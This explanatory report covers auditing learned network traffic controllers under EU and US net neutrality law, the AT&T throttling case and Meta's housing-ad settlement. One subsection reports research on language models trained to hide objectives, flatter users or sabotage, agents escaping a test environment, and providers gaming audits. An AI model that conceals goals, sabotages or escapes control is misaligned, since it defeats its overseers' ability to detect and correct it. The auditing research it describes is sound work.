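The AI Act therefore leaves out nearly everything a neutrality investigator cares about. A controller that limits a rival's video to 2 Mbit/s would not be covered, because it endangers nobody. One that reserves capacity for ambulance dispatch might be covered, but the duties would then focus on whether the reservation fails safely, not on whose traffic it slows.

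The duties do not yet apply, even to systems that qualify. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before that date. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

### What survives in the United States

American providers have no federal neutrality duty, so federal regulators cannot ask them to justify a measure as European regulators can. A 2010 disclosure rule is still in force, and it requires providers to publish accurate information about their network management practices, performance and commercial terms. In its 2017 order repealing the neutrality bans, the FCC specified that this includes any blocking, throttling or paid priority, and how the provider manages congestion.

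Since 2024, providers have also had to display a label for each plan, modelled on food nutrition labels. It lists the price, typical speeds, delay and data allowance, but for network management it only links to the provider's policy. Congress ordered the labels in 2021, so the FCC cannot abolish them by itself, but in October 2025 it proposed trimming them. Among other changes, providers would no longer have to offer the labels in machine-readable form or keep old ones for two years. Old labels help a regulator show that a description was false, because they record what the provider was saying at the time.

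### AT&T's "unlimited" plans

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its best-known traffic management case was against AT&T, which stopped offering unlimited mobile data to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing ones keep their plans. From 2011, AT&T slowed those customers' data for the rest of the billing month once they had used a certain amount, sometimes as little as 2 gigabytes. The FTC sued in October 2014, alleging that AT&T had slowed data for at least 3.5 million customers, in some cases by nearly 90%.

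The FTC charged AT&T with unfairness for slowing customers who had signed contracts for unlimited data, and with deception for not adequately disclosing this to them. AT&T answered that the FTC had no power over common carriers. A panel of the appeals court in San Francisco agreed in 2016, but the full court reversed it in 2018, holding that the exemption protects only a company's common-carrier activities. Because broadband is now an information service again, the FTC can act against internet providers.

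AT&T settled in November 2019 for $60 million, to be paid as partial refunds, or about $17 each if split evenly among 3.5 million customers. The settlement also requires AT&T to prominently disclose any important limits when it advertises the speed or amount of its data, including when it calls the data "unlimited". It does not stop AT&T from slowing heavy users, and a neutrality rule might not have either, since AT&T slowed all applications alike.

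The FTC can also use deception law to see inside a traffic management system, because it can compel a company under investigation to produce documents and testimony. But providers can lower their legal risk by being vague. A claim that software "may manage traffic to improve the customer experience" is harder for the FTC to disprove than a promise to treat all applications equally. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, as the FTC alleged against AT&T. However, AT&T knew its own thresholds, while a provider with a learned controller may not know which customers it slows most.

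### Three kinds of disclosure

Calls for "transparency" often fail to distinguish between a public statement, a confidential answer to a regulator, and technical access to the system:

| Disclosure | Who sees it | What it can show about a learned policy | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Everyone | Purpose, inputs, average effects | EU Article 4; US disclosure rule and labels |
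| Confidential answer | Regulator | Targets, weights, training data, updates, the provider's reasons | EU Article 5; FTC investigation |
| Technical access | Regulator or its experts | What the controller did and, with a test copy, what it would do in other conditions | Partly unsettled in the EU; mainly lawsuits and settlements in the US |

A public statement can describe a written rule completely, as Comcast's published thresholds did, but for a learned policy it describes what the provider intends. A provider might write that it prioritises calls and treats all calling apps alike. If its classifier often fails to recognise calls on a new app, the claim of equal treatment is false, and the provider might not know. The statement would also stay the same after retraining, even if the policy's behaviour changed. Publishing all the neural network's parameters would not help either, since nobody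 can work out a rule from them.

A confidential answer can be far more detailed, but it is still the provider's own account. Comcast eventually told the FCC the decisive fact about its system. Rogers told the CRTC that misclassification was very rare, but the regulator's tests suggested otherwise. A provider with a learned controller is more likely to give an inaccurate account, as Rogers appears to have done, so a regulator should also ask for the test results and records behind the answer.

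With technical access, regulators do not have to rely on the provider's description of its system, but code, logs and a test copy reveal different things. The training code contains the objective, including any reward for keeping customers, but not what the controller learned from it. Logs show how the system treated customers' traffic, but only in situations that arose. With a test copy, an auditor can change one input, such as a customer's monthly payment, and see whether the speeds change.

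### Trade secrets and security

Providers and their suppliers object that a scheduler is a commercial product and that disclosing its design would reveal it to competitors. This is a good argument against publishing the design, but a weak one against showing it to a regulator. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets does not affect laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities, and regulators routinely handle confidential business data. That works only if companies trust them, which is one reason epicenter.works wants investigations to stay with independent regulators rather than move towards the Commission.

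The AI Act does not cover most traffic controllers, but its rules for high-risk systems offer a useful compromise. Authorities first get the documentation and the training data. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the other material have proved insufficient. A neutrality regulator could follow the same sequence and would seldom need the code, because the weights and targets are settings that a provider can list separately.

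Security is a stronger objection to disclosure when a system filters attacks, because attackers who know how it detects them can evade it. The FCC accepted this in 2010, when it exempted information that would compromise network security from public disclosure. The usual solution is to disclose such information only to the regulator. The objection is weaker for congestion rules, though providers sometimes argue that customers would game a published threshold. A Comcast subscriber who stayed below 70% of the speed they paid for to avoid losing priority was doing what the rule was meant to achieve.

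Logs also raise a privacy problem because they record what individual customers did. A regulator can reduce this problem by inspecting the logs on the provider's premises, having the provider remove customers' identities first, or running a test copy of the system on artificial traffic.

Ownership may be a harder problem than secrecy. The software often belongs to an equipment supplier, and the provider may never have seen the code. Article 5 places obligations on companies that provide communications to the public, not on their equipment suppliers. A regulator can therefore demand the settings and logs from the provider but may find that nobody it can compel is able to hand over the rest. Providers could avoid this by writing regulatory access into their purchase contracts. A sealed test copy, which accepts inputs and returns allocations without revealing its code, would often be enough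 and easier for a supplier to accept.

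## Auditing the objective of a learned optimizer

A regulator that has a sealed test copy of a controller, its logs and a list of its settings still has to work out what the controller favours. No regulator appears to have done this for a live network. But researchers have tried most parts of such an audit separately, on video streaming, clinical prediction models and language models, and a regulator could combine them. The audit has to include experiments on the controller, because the provider's records can fit a lawful objective and an unlawful one equally well.

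### Two objectives behind the same speeds

In the two-user cell, A could reach 20 Mbit/s alone and B only 5 Mbit/s. Their logged speeds of 15 and 1.25 Mbit/s fit both proportional fairness with a commercial weight of 3 on A and an unweighted alpha-fair objective with α of about 0.56.

Let *a* and *b* be the speeds that A and B could reach alone, *t* the fraction of airtime that goes to A, and *w* the weight on A. The optimizer maximises

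*w* *U*(*at*) + *U*(*b*(1 − *t*))

where *U* is the alpha-fair formula. At the best split, a sliver of extra airtime for A adds exactly as much to the total as its loss to B takes away:

*w* *a* (*at*)^(−α) = *b* (*b*(1 − *t*))^(−α)

Collecting the terms in *t* on one side gives

*t*/(1 − *t*) = *w*^(1/α) × (*a*/*b*)^((1−α)/α)

The left side is the ratio of A's airtime to B's, which is 3 here. The right side is a weight factor multiplied by a signal factor, and an auditor can get only their product from the logs. If α is 1, the signal factor is 1 and the weight must be 3. If the weight is 1, the signal factor must equal 3, so 4^((1−α)/α) = 3 and α is about 0.56. Every α between these two values also has a weight that fits, such as about 1.6 for α = 0.75.

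Now swap the signals, so that A could reach 5 Mbit/s and B 20. The weight factor stays the same because it belongs to A, but the signal factor turns upside down:

| Objective | Original cell | Signals swapped | Both signals strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 3, α = 1 | 15 and 1.25 | 3.75 and 5 | 15 and 5 |
| Weight 1.6, α = 0.75 | 15 and 1.25 | 2.7 and 9.1 | 13.1 and 6.9 |
| No weight, α = 0.56 | 15 and 1.25 | 1.25 and 15 | 10 and 10 |

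(Speeds of A and B in Mbit/s.)

The swap also lets the regulator calculate both α and the weight. Multiplying the airtime ratios from before and after the swap cancels the signal factor, and dividing them cancels the weight. In the middle row the ratios are 3 and 1.19. Their quotient of 2.52 gives α = 0.75, and their product of 3.57 then gives a weight of 1.6. A regulator who only needs to know whether the controller favours A can give both users the same signal. If nothing else about them differs, an uneven airtime split must come from the weight.

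Real logs can partly stand in for a swap, because they cover thousands of cells and in some of them the customer who pays more has the weaker signal. But customers who pay more probably also have newer phones, live in places with better coverage and use different applications, and any of these could explain a difference in speed. The regulator can avoid this problem in a test copy by changing only the signal.

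The swap cannot show whether A's weight comes from a faster plan or a churn score. The regulator needs the training code and the provider's documents to determine that.

### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named "degeneracy" as a key difficulty, meaning that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal.

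*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two causes of this ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in their units. Multiplying every weight in a scheduler by ten changes no decision in any cell, so a regulator can ignore the difference. Other rewards, like the objectives in the two-user cell, produce the same behavior in the observed environment but different behavior elsewhere. More data from the same environment doesn't separate them, but data from a well-chosen new one can. The paper proves that an observer who can design environments freely needs only a small number of them, growing with the logarithm of the problem's size. An observer restricted to a fixed list can do nearly as well as possible by always picking the environment that reveals the most.

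Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward up to a constant, if the agent keeps some randomness in its choices. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for identifiability that an auditor can check in advance, including when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The published rewards of slice controllers have roughly that form, so a regulator could in principle calculate beforehand whether its planned tests will determine the weights.

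These results assume that the agent maximises its reward, or comes close in a known way, but a trained controller may do neither. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network controller that raises throughput by violating its latency constraints, which earns a high reward but defeats the purpose.

The reward in a provider's documents may also differ from the one in its training code. *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (2025) derives a reward for a slice controller from the stated optimisation problem, then replaces it because the derived version mainly pushed the controller to request less spectrum and made training almost impossible. In the plotted case, both rewards peak at 55 resource blocks, so a perfect optimizer would make the same choice under either. But a trained controller rarely chooses exactly the peak value,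 and the two rewards score nearby choices differently, so the regulator needs the reward from the code.

It should also expect to infer only a range for each parameter of the objective from the policy's behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write less toxic text and compared its answers with the original model's. From these pairs they inferred a probability distribution over reward weights, which narrowed with each round of evidence. When they trained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. A network regulator could similarly report that α lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and A's weight between 2.6 and 3.4.

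### A procedure for a regulator

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix the question and the protected comparison | Tried on clinical prediction models |
| Obtain the objective, weights, constraints, inputs and change history | Researchers have shared slice controllers with each other; a proposal for regulators |
| Check that the deployed version matches the test copy | Proposal |
| Replay logged demand through the test copy | Tried on video streaming |
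| Change one input at a time | Tried on clinical prediction models |
| Compare with a simple application-agnostic rule | Proposal as a regulatory test |
| Report with error bounds | Tried on clinical prediction models |

An audit question should name two cases that the rule requires the controller to treat alike, and list what else must be equal. For example, do two customers on a full cell with the same signal, plan and kind of traffic get the same speed, even if their churn scores differ? Asking whether the controller is "fair" is too vague, because each side can pick the measure that suits it after seeing the results.

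The regulator should also decide in advance how large a difference must be to count as a problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients fare. They mixed these with eight clean models and asked GPT-6 Astra to audit them all using only queries. They set the judging rules before any run and expected at most 10% of the reported problems to fail their check, but 60% failed, mostly because the AI reported irregularities too small to count. If they had set the threshold afterwards, they could have chosen one that made the auditor look precise.

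The company under audit should not choose the questions. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

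Next, the regulator collects the objective and everything related to it. A controller's reward can be short enough to read. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) examines a system whose reward is a weighted sum of one measurement for each of three slices: speed for broadband, packets sent for connected machines, and the amount of data waiting in the queue for the low-delay slice, which has a negative weight. The team ran one version that prioritised broadband and another that prioritised low delay. The three weights reveal most of the operator's priorities. The regulator should still ask what each measurement leaves out, since a queue also shrinks when the base station drops packets.

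A list of the policy's inputs can also mislead a regulator. That controller takes ten successive readings of three measurements for each slice, and a separate neural network condenses these 90 numbers into nine before they reach the policy. A provider that disclosed only those nine would give the regulator almost no useful information.

The change history should record every retraining and every new weight, and who or what made the change. If several automated agents manage the same network, it may be hard to work out afterwards which one made a change. Figetakis and Refaey (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap in AI-based Network Management*, trained a model to identify which of three agents had made a change. It was right in 96 of 100 tests, but they tested it only in a simulation with eight network elements. Requiring each agent to sign its changes in a log would be simpler.

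The regulator can check that its test copy matches the controller running on the network by comparing their fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The regulator should take the controller's fingerprint from running equipment, at times it chooses. It can also feed logged inputs into the copy and check whether the copy makes the logged decisions.

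Replaying logged demand can mislead, because the logs reflect the old controller's decisions. If that controller held a film to 5 Mbit/s, the player lowered the resolution, and the log shows demand of only 5 Mbit/s. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) retuned an algorithm that chooses video quality and used logs of real streaming sessions to predict how often playback would stall. A conventional replay predicted 1.34 times as much stalling as with a rival algorithm, but in live use there was only 0.7 times as much.

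Their own method corrects for this bias, though its predictions of stalling were still off by up to 28%. It needs data from a randomised trial, in which each viewer is assigned an algorithm by chance. A mobile provider could produce such data by randomly assigning cells to a few known schedulers for some weeks before the audit.

The regulator then changes one input at a time and records how the shares move. The swap test changes the signal, and other tests would change a customer's monthly payment, churn score, slice or traffic pattern. Liu and Yang's results suggest that queries can reveal a great deal about a numerical model, since the AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Some of the flaws affected only patients who met two or three conditions at once, and the auditor found all of those. A commercial weight might apply only to high-paying customers on full cells, so the regulator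 should repeat each change with several combinations of the other inputs. It may not need an AI auditor for this, because a script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

The regulator can judge the controller's shares by running a simple application-agnostic rule on the same demand, such as an equal split of airtime or the rule that Comcast published. In the two-user cell, equal airtime delivers 12.5 Mbit/s in total and the weighted controller delivers 16.25, so the provider can argue that its controller carries 30% more data. After the swap, equal airtime still delivers 12.5 Mbit/s, but the weighted controller delivers only 8.75. The unweighted controller delivers 16.25 Mbit/s in both cells, so efficiency cannot explain the weight.

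The error bounds depend on the number of independent tests. In Liu and Yang's trial, the three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 independent results and gave a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. Counting all 72 runs would have narrowed it to about 88% to 99%. For a network, the independent units are cells and separately trained versions of the optimizer, not the millions of packets. A clean result needs a bound as well. If 300 randomly drawn scenarios reveal no favouritism, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such scenarios contain any, but this bound doesn't apply to conditions outside the range sampled.

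The report should also give the rate of false alarms. In Liu and Yang's trial, 21 of 24 runs on the clean models listed at least one problem. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) suggests testing an auditing system on functions whose correct verdict is known in advance. A regulator could do this by training several neutral controllers and several with a hidden weight, and mixing them with the provider's.

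### What happened when auditors looked for hidden objectives

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find an objective deliberately planted in a language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues first did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

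AI agents have since attempted the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were essential. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

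AuditBench broadens the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent investigate each model and make ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second model write varied texts for the target to continue. A tool that pushed the models towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, because they admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent. The training method mattered about as much as the tools, since average success ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent running on a current model would probably do better.

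False alarms are a problem here too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor that did not know what to look for examined a language model with no planted behaviour. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having goals, the auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 8% of the time. With two other sets of instructions, it did so about half the time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, and five models are a small sample.

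Much of this does not transfer directly to a network controller, which an auditor cannot question because it produces allocations, not text. The tools for reading a model's internals mostly don't fit either. Jiang and colleagues studied a language model that answers questions about mobile signalling and found the features that represent handover, the transfer of a phone from one cell to another. Removing these features cut the model's accuracy on handover tasks from 96% to zero, while removing the same number of random features barely changed it. But they say the method does not work for the reinforcement learning functions common in radio networks.

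*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* surveys other tools that explain learned radio controllers. One of them, EXPLORA, links each action to the network conditions in which the controller takes it. Fiandrino and colleagues used these explanations to replace poor actions, which raised the median transmission rate by 4%. But nobody seems to have tested whether such a tool would expose a planted commercial weight.

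A controller is easier to audit than a language model in other respects. It has far fewer inputs, they are all numbers, and each query takes little compute. When Liu and Yang also gave their auditor the internal weights of two neural networks, its descriptions reproduced the networks' output barely better than with queries alone (an *R*² of 0.951 against 0.947). For a controller, the closest equivalent to searching a language model's training data is reading the reward in the training code, which is far shorter than that data.

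Auditors may also perform better on planted objectives than they would on a real system, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A controller that learned to slow bursty traffic as a side effect has no hidden goal, only a pattern of treatment that nobody chose. Experiments on its inputs would reveal that pattern, but a search for a hidden goal might miss it.

### How the audit can fail

The test copy may differ from the live system. For example, the live controller might receive churn scores from another database every hour, while the copy gets a default value of zero. Tests on the copy would then find no effect of churn, even if the live controller uses it. The regulator can detect this problem by running logged inputs through the copy and comparing its decisions with the logged ones, which would differ mainly for customers with high churn scores. Many controllers choose partly at random,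 so the regulator should first measure how often the copy's decisions change when the same input is repeated.

Retraining can make the findings out of date. A similar problem affected a 2020 study of polarisation when Facebook's algorithm changed without notice, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). Jiang and colleagues note that a full new audit after every update takes substantial resources, and that general measures of similarity between two versions can stay high even when the few features that matter change. With fewer resources, the regulator could rerun a fixed set of a few hundred scenarios, including the swap test, after each update and audit again if the shares move by more than an agreed amount.

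A provider that knows these scenarios can tune its controller to pass them. Godinot and colleagues calculated how few answers a provider may need to change to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, half about each of two groups, to a model that answers yes or no, and the model exceeds the permitted gap between the groups by one percentage point. The provider can pass by changing two answers. By their formula, an auditor that already knows the correct answers to 20 of the queries has about a 10% chance of noticing. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts and then deleted the adverts that those searches returned.

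One solution is to make the provider answer many more queries than the auditor will check. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve only the answers it wants, without revealing which ones those are. To be sure of passing, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which makes the cheating easier to detect. A network regulator could likewise request allocations for 10,000 scenarios and secretly score only 400 of them.

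Tests can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because artificial traffic may not resemble what the controller trained on. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how well audit sessions with coding models pass for real use. The sessions' score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor worked with real instructions, tools and code. Scenarios for testing a controller should therefore come from recent logs. If the controller does much better on scenarios it has met before than on fresh ones, the regulator should not trust the results from the old scenarios.

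### Objectives or outcomes

A regulator could measure only who gets what, without examining the optimizer's objective. This takes fewer resources and fits European law, which doesn't require a regulator to prove a motive. It also catches side effects that nobody wrote into the reward. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing power improved such measurements more than deeper access to a model's internals did. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate how differently each treated two groups. But access was decisive for telling whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or its answer to some other input.

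Outcomes on the live network cover only the conditions that occurred, so a weight that matters only on full cells has no visible effect in a quiet month. They are also ambiguous, like the logs from the two-user cell. Reading the objective helps with both problems because the regulator learns which conditions to create. If the reward contains a churn term, the regulator should vary the churn score on a full cell, even if no customer has complained.

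However, the objective alone is poor evidence. An audit of only the code would pass a provider that slows a rival's video through a low speed target, and fail one whose churn term has no effect. The finding should therefore rest on how the controller treats two matched cases in the test copy, measured under conditions the regulator chose.

A regulator can start with the least expensive method, monitoring speeds on every network all year. It would ask for a test copy if a difference remains after accounting for signal, plan and kind of traffic, and for the training code if the difference also remains after a swap. The early stages could miss a hidden weight that affects few customers, so the regulator should also pick a few controllers at random each year for the full procedure.

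## Setting a remedy that can be checked: the Meta advertising settlement

Once an audit has shown that a controller favours someone, the regulator has to decide what to order. Germany's regulator banned the criterion behind StreamOn, and Comcast replaced its system with a published rule. A regulator could instead let the learned system keep running and limit how unequal its results may be. The best-documented example is the 2022 advertising settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could keep the learned system that decides who sees housing adverts, but it had to hold the results within agreed percentages, and an outside firm would check that it did.

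### The experiments on Facebook

The government's case began before the main evidence appeared. In August 2018, an official of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint that Facebook's advertising broke the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in housing. Facebook answered that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part in discrimination. In April 2019, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) provided evidence that it did.

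An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the advert. Each time Facebook has space to show someone an advert, it holds an auction, and the result depends on the bids and on how relevant Facebook predicts each advert will be to that person. To isolate Facebook's effect on who saw an advert, the researchers bought adverts like any other customer, gave them the same audience and changed one thing at a time. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, which were shown millions of times. Facebook did not report the race of the people reached, so the researchers built audiences in which a person's location indicated their race.

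Identical adverts reached audiences that were more than 55% men on very low budgets and less than 45% men on high ones, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. The content mattered more than the budget. With the same targeting, an advert about bodybuilding could reach an audience of over 80% men, and one about cosmetics over 90% women. The team then made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden picture, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images itself and not just reacting to viewers' clicks.

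The same thing happened with job and housing adverts. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached 85% women, and adverts for taxi company jobs reached 75% Black users. The audience for housing adverts ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own adverts and not job or housing adverts in general. But the results show that an advertiser can target everyone equally and still reach a skewed audience.

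### How the Variance Reduction System works

The case was the Justice Department's first on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, and promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines what the system must compare, and Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta's own engineers, describe how it works:

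1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advert of any kind in the past 30 days.
2. It calculates each group's share of that audience, giving more weight to people who saw more adverts in those 30 days.
3. Once the advert is running, it calculates each group's share of the advert's impressions.
4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. Meta calls the result variance, though it is not the variance of statistics. It is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two sets match.
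5. When the advert enters another auction, a learned controller decides whether to raise the bid for the person in question. It receives a numerical summary of that person's behaviour and a note of which groups have had too few impressions so far.
6. Meta multiplies the bid by a fixed factor, and the auction continues as usual.

Here is an invented advert, with shares in percent:

| Group | Eligible audience | Impressions at first | Impressions after adjustment |
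|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 | 32 | 26 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| White | 55 | 43 | 50 |
| Other | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Variance | | 13 | 6 |

The controller learns by gaining a point for each impression that goes to a group with too few and losing one for each impression that goes to a group with too many. Meta trains one controller for sex and one for race, and a hand-written voting rule combines their decisions. In a two-week live test, the version that could also lower bids cut the share of adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The reductions in simulation were 92% and 68%, so a regulator that tests a remedy only in simulation should expect it to do worse on the live system.

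Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which compares a person's surname and postcode with census figures to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each racial group. Meta adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals, and does not store race, whether stated or estimated, in its user database.

The controller's summary of each person also leaves out sex and race, so the controller can steer an advert towards women only if their behaviour indicates their sex. The remedy therefore depends on the same kind of proxy that probably caused the skew.

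### The agreed percentages and the reviewer

The parties needed until January 2023 to agree on the numbers. The letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets the percentage of housing adverts that must stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%, with deadlines at the end of April, August and December 2023. The last column gives the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer's fifth report. All figures are for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions:

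| Limit on variance | April 2023 | August 2023 | December 2023 | Achieved, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets for all adverts with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower, and Meta met those too. Adverts with fewer than 300 impressions had no target. The final targets were fairly loose on race, allowing 19% of the larger adverts to exceed a variance of 10%.

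Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse received the impression counts for each advert, recalculated the variance and compared its percentages with Meta's. They matched exactly, which rules out an arithmetic error but not an error in the counts, which Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested the calculation on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how Meta turned race probabilities into groups, and that Meta's process left out some impressions, for example when a user's sex was unknown. It judged Meta's choices reasonable and the omissions too small to change the verdict.

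The settlement would also have let Guidehouse request any further information it believed necessary to verify the percentages, and a dispute with Meta could have ended up in court. The penalties for missing a target were mild. Meta would have had to explain the failure and how it would fix it, and formal dispute resolution over missed targets could have begun only after two failed periods in a row.

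### What outside researchers found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used adverts for other things, such as hair products and golf, because Meta requires the label on real housing adverts. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

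The researchers did not know Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adverts that the system had adjusted. The test would therefore miss an error that shifted all those adverts in the same direction. It confirms that the system pulls different adverts towards a similar audience, which is slightly weaker than confirming that this audience is the right one.

Across 36 pairs, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert. The researchers call this levelling down, meaning the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

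They also found three weaknesses in the settlement itself:

- The percentages count impressions and not people. If 100 men see an advert once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance can be zero.
- Every advert above the minimum size counts the same. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving most impressions unadjusted. There is no evidence that it did so, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the system would cover all housing adverts, but the percentages alone could not have revealed it.
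- Nothing in the settlement stops Meta from meeting the targets by levelling down.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) promised to extend the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested this with only the hair advert. Black users received 43% to 44% of impressions when it was labelled as a housing advert and 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, close to the 60% to 65% they received when it had no label. A single advert is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Meta doing more where it had a target to meet.

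The cost was also partly avoidable. The researchers split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In most comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group for the same money.

### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta and the government could have asked the court to amend it, but there seems to be no public notice of an extension, so it has probably expired. That would have ended the reviewer's checks, Meta's duty to meet the percentages, and the government's promise not to sue over the same practices. The public record had become sparse well before then. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, which dates from January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the last from October 2024.

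Meta has kept the restrictions on what advertisers may select. Its developer guide, *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars housing, job and financial advertisers from choosing an audience by sex or postcode. In November 2026 its advertising policy, *Discriminatory Practices*, still required them to label their adverts. Neither page mentions the Variance Reduction System, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs it. Anyone can find out by repeating the paired test, which would cost $1,440 for all 36 pairs at $20 an advert.

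Courts may still consider adverts that the settlement did not cover. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, alleging that Meta's system steers for-profit college adverts towards Black users and public college adverts towards white users (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The court refused to dismiss the case that July (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed*, 2025).

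### Three remedies compared

| | Ban a criterion | Replace the system with a published rule | Limit the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a regulator can verify | Contracts, settings and lists of inputs | The whole rule | The result, if the counts are right |
| Cost to efficiency | Small, if the criterion served no technical purpose | Whatever the optimizer gained over the rule | About 10% fewer people reached in the Meta tests |
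| Ease of evasion | Easy for a learned system that finds a proxy | Hard | Possible through the choice of what to count |
| After retraining | The ban stays, but the system can learn a new proxy | Nothing to retrain | The limit applies to each new version |

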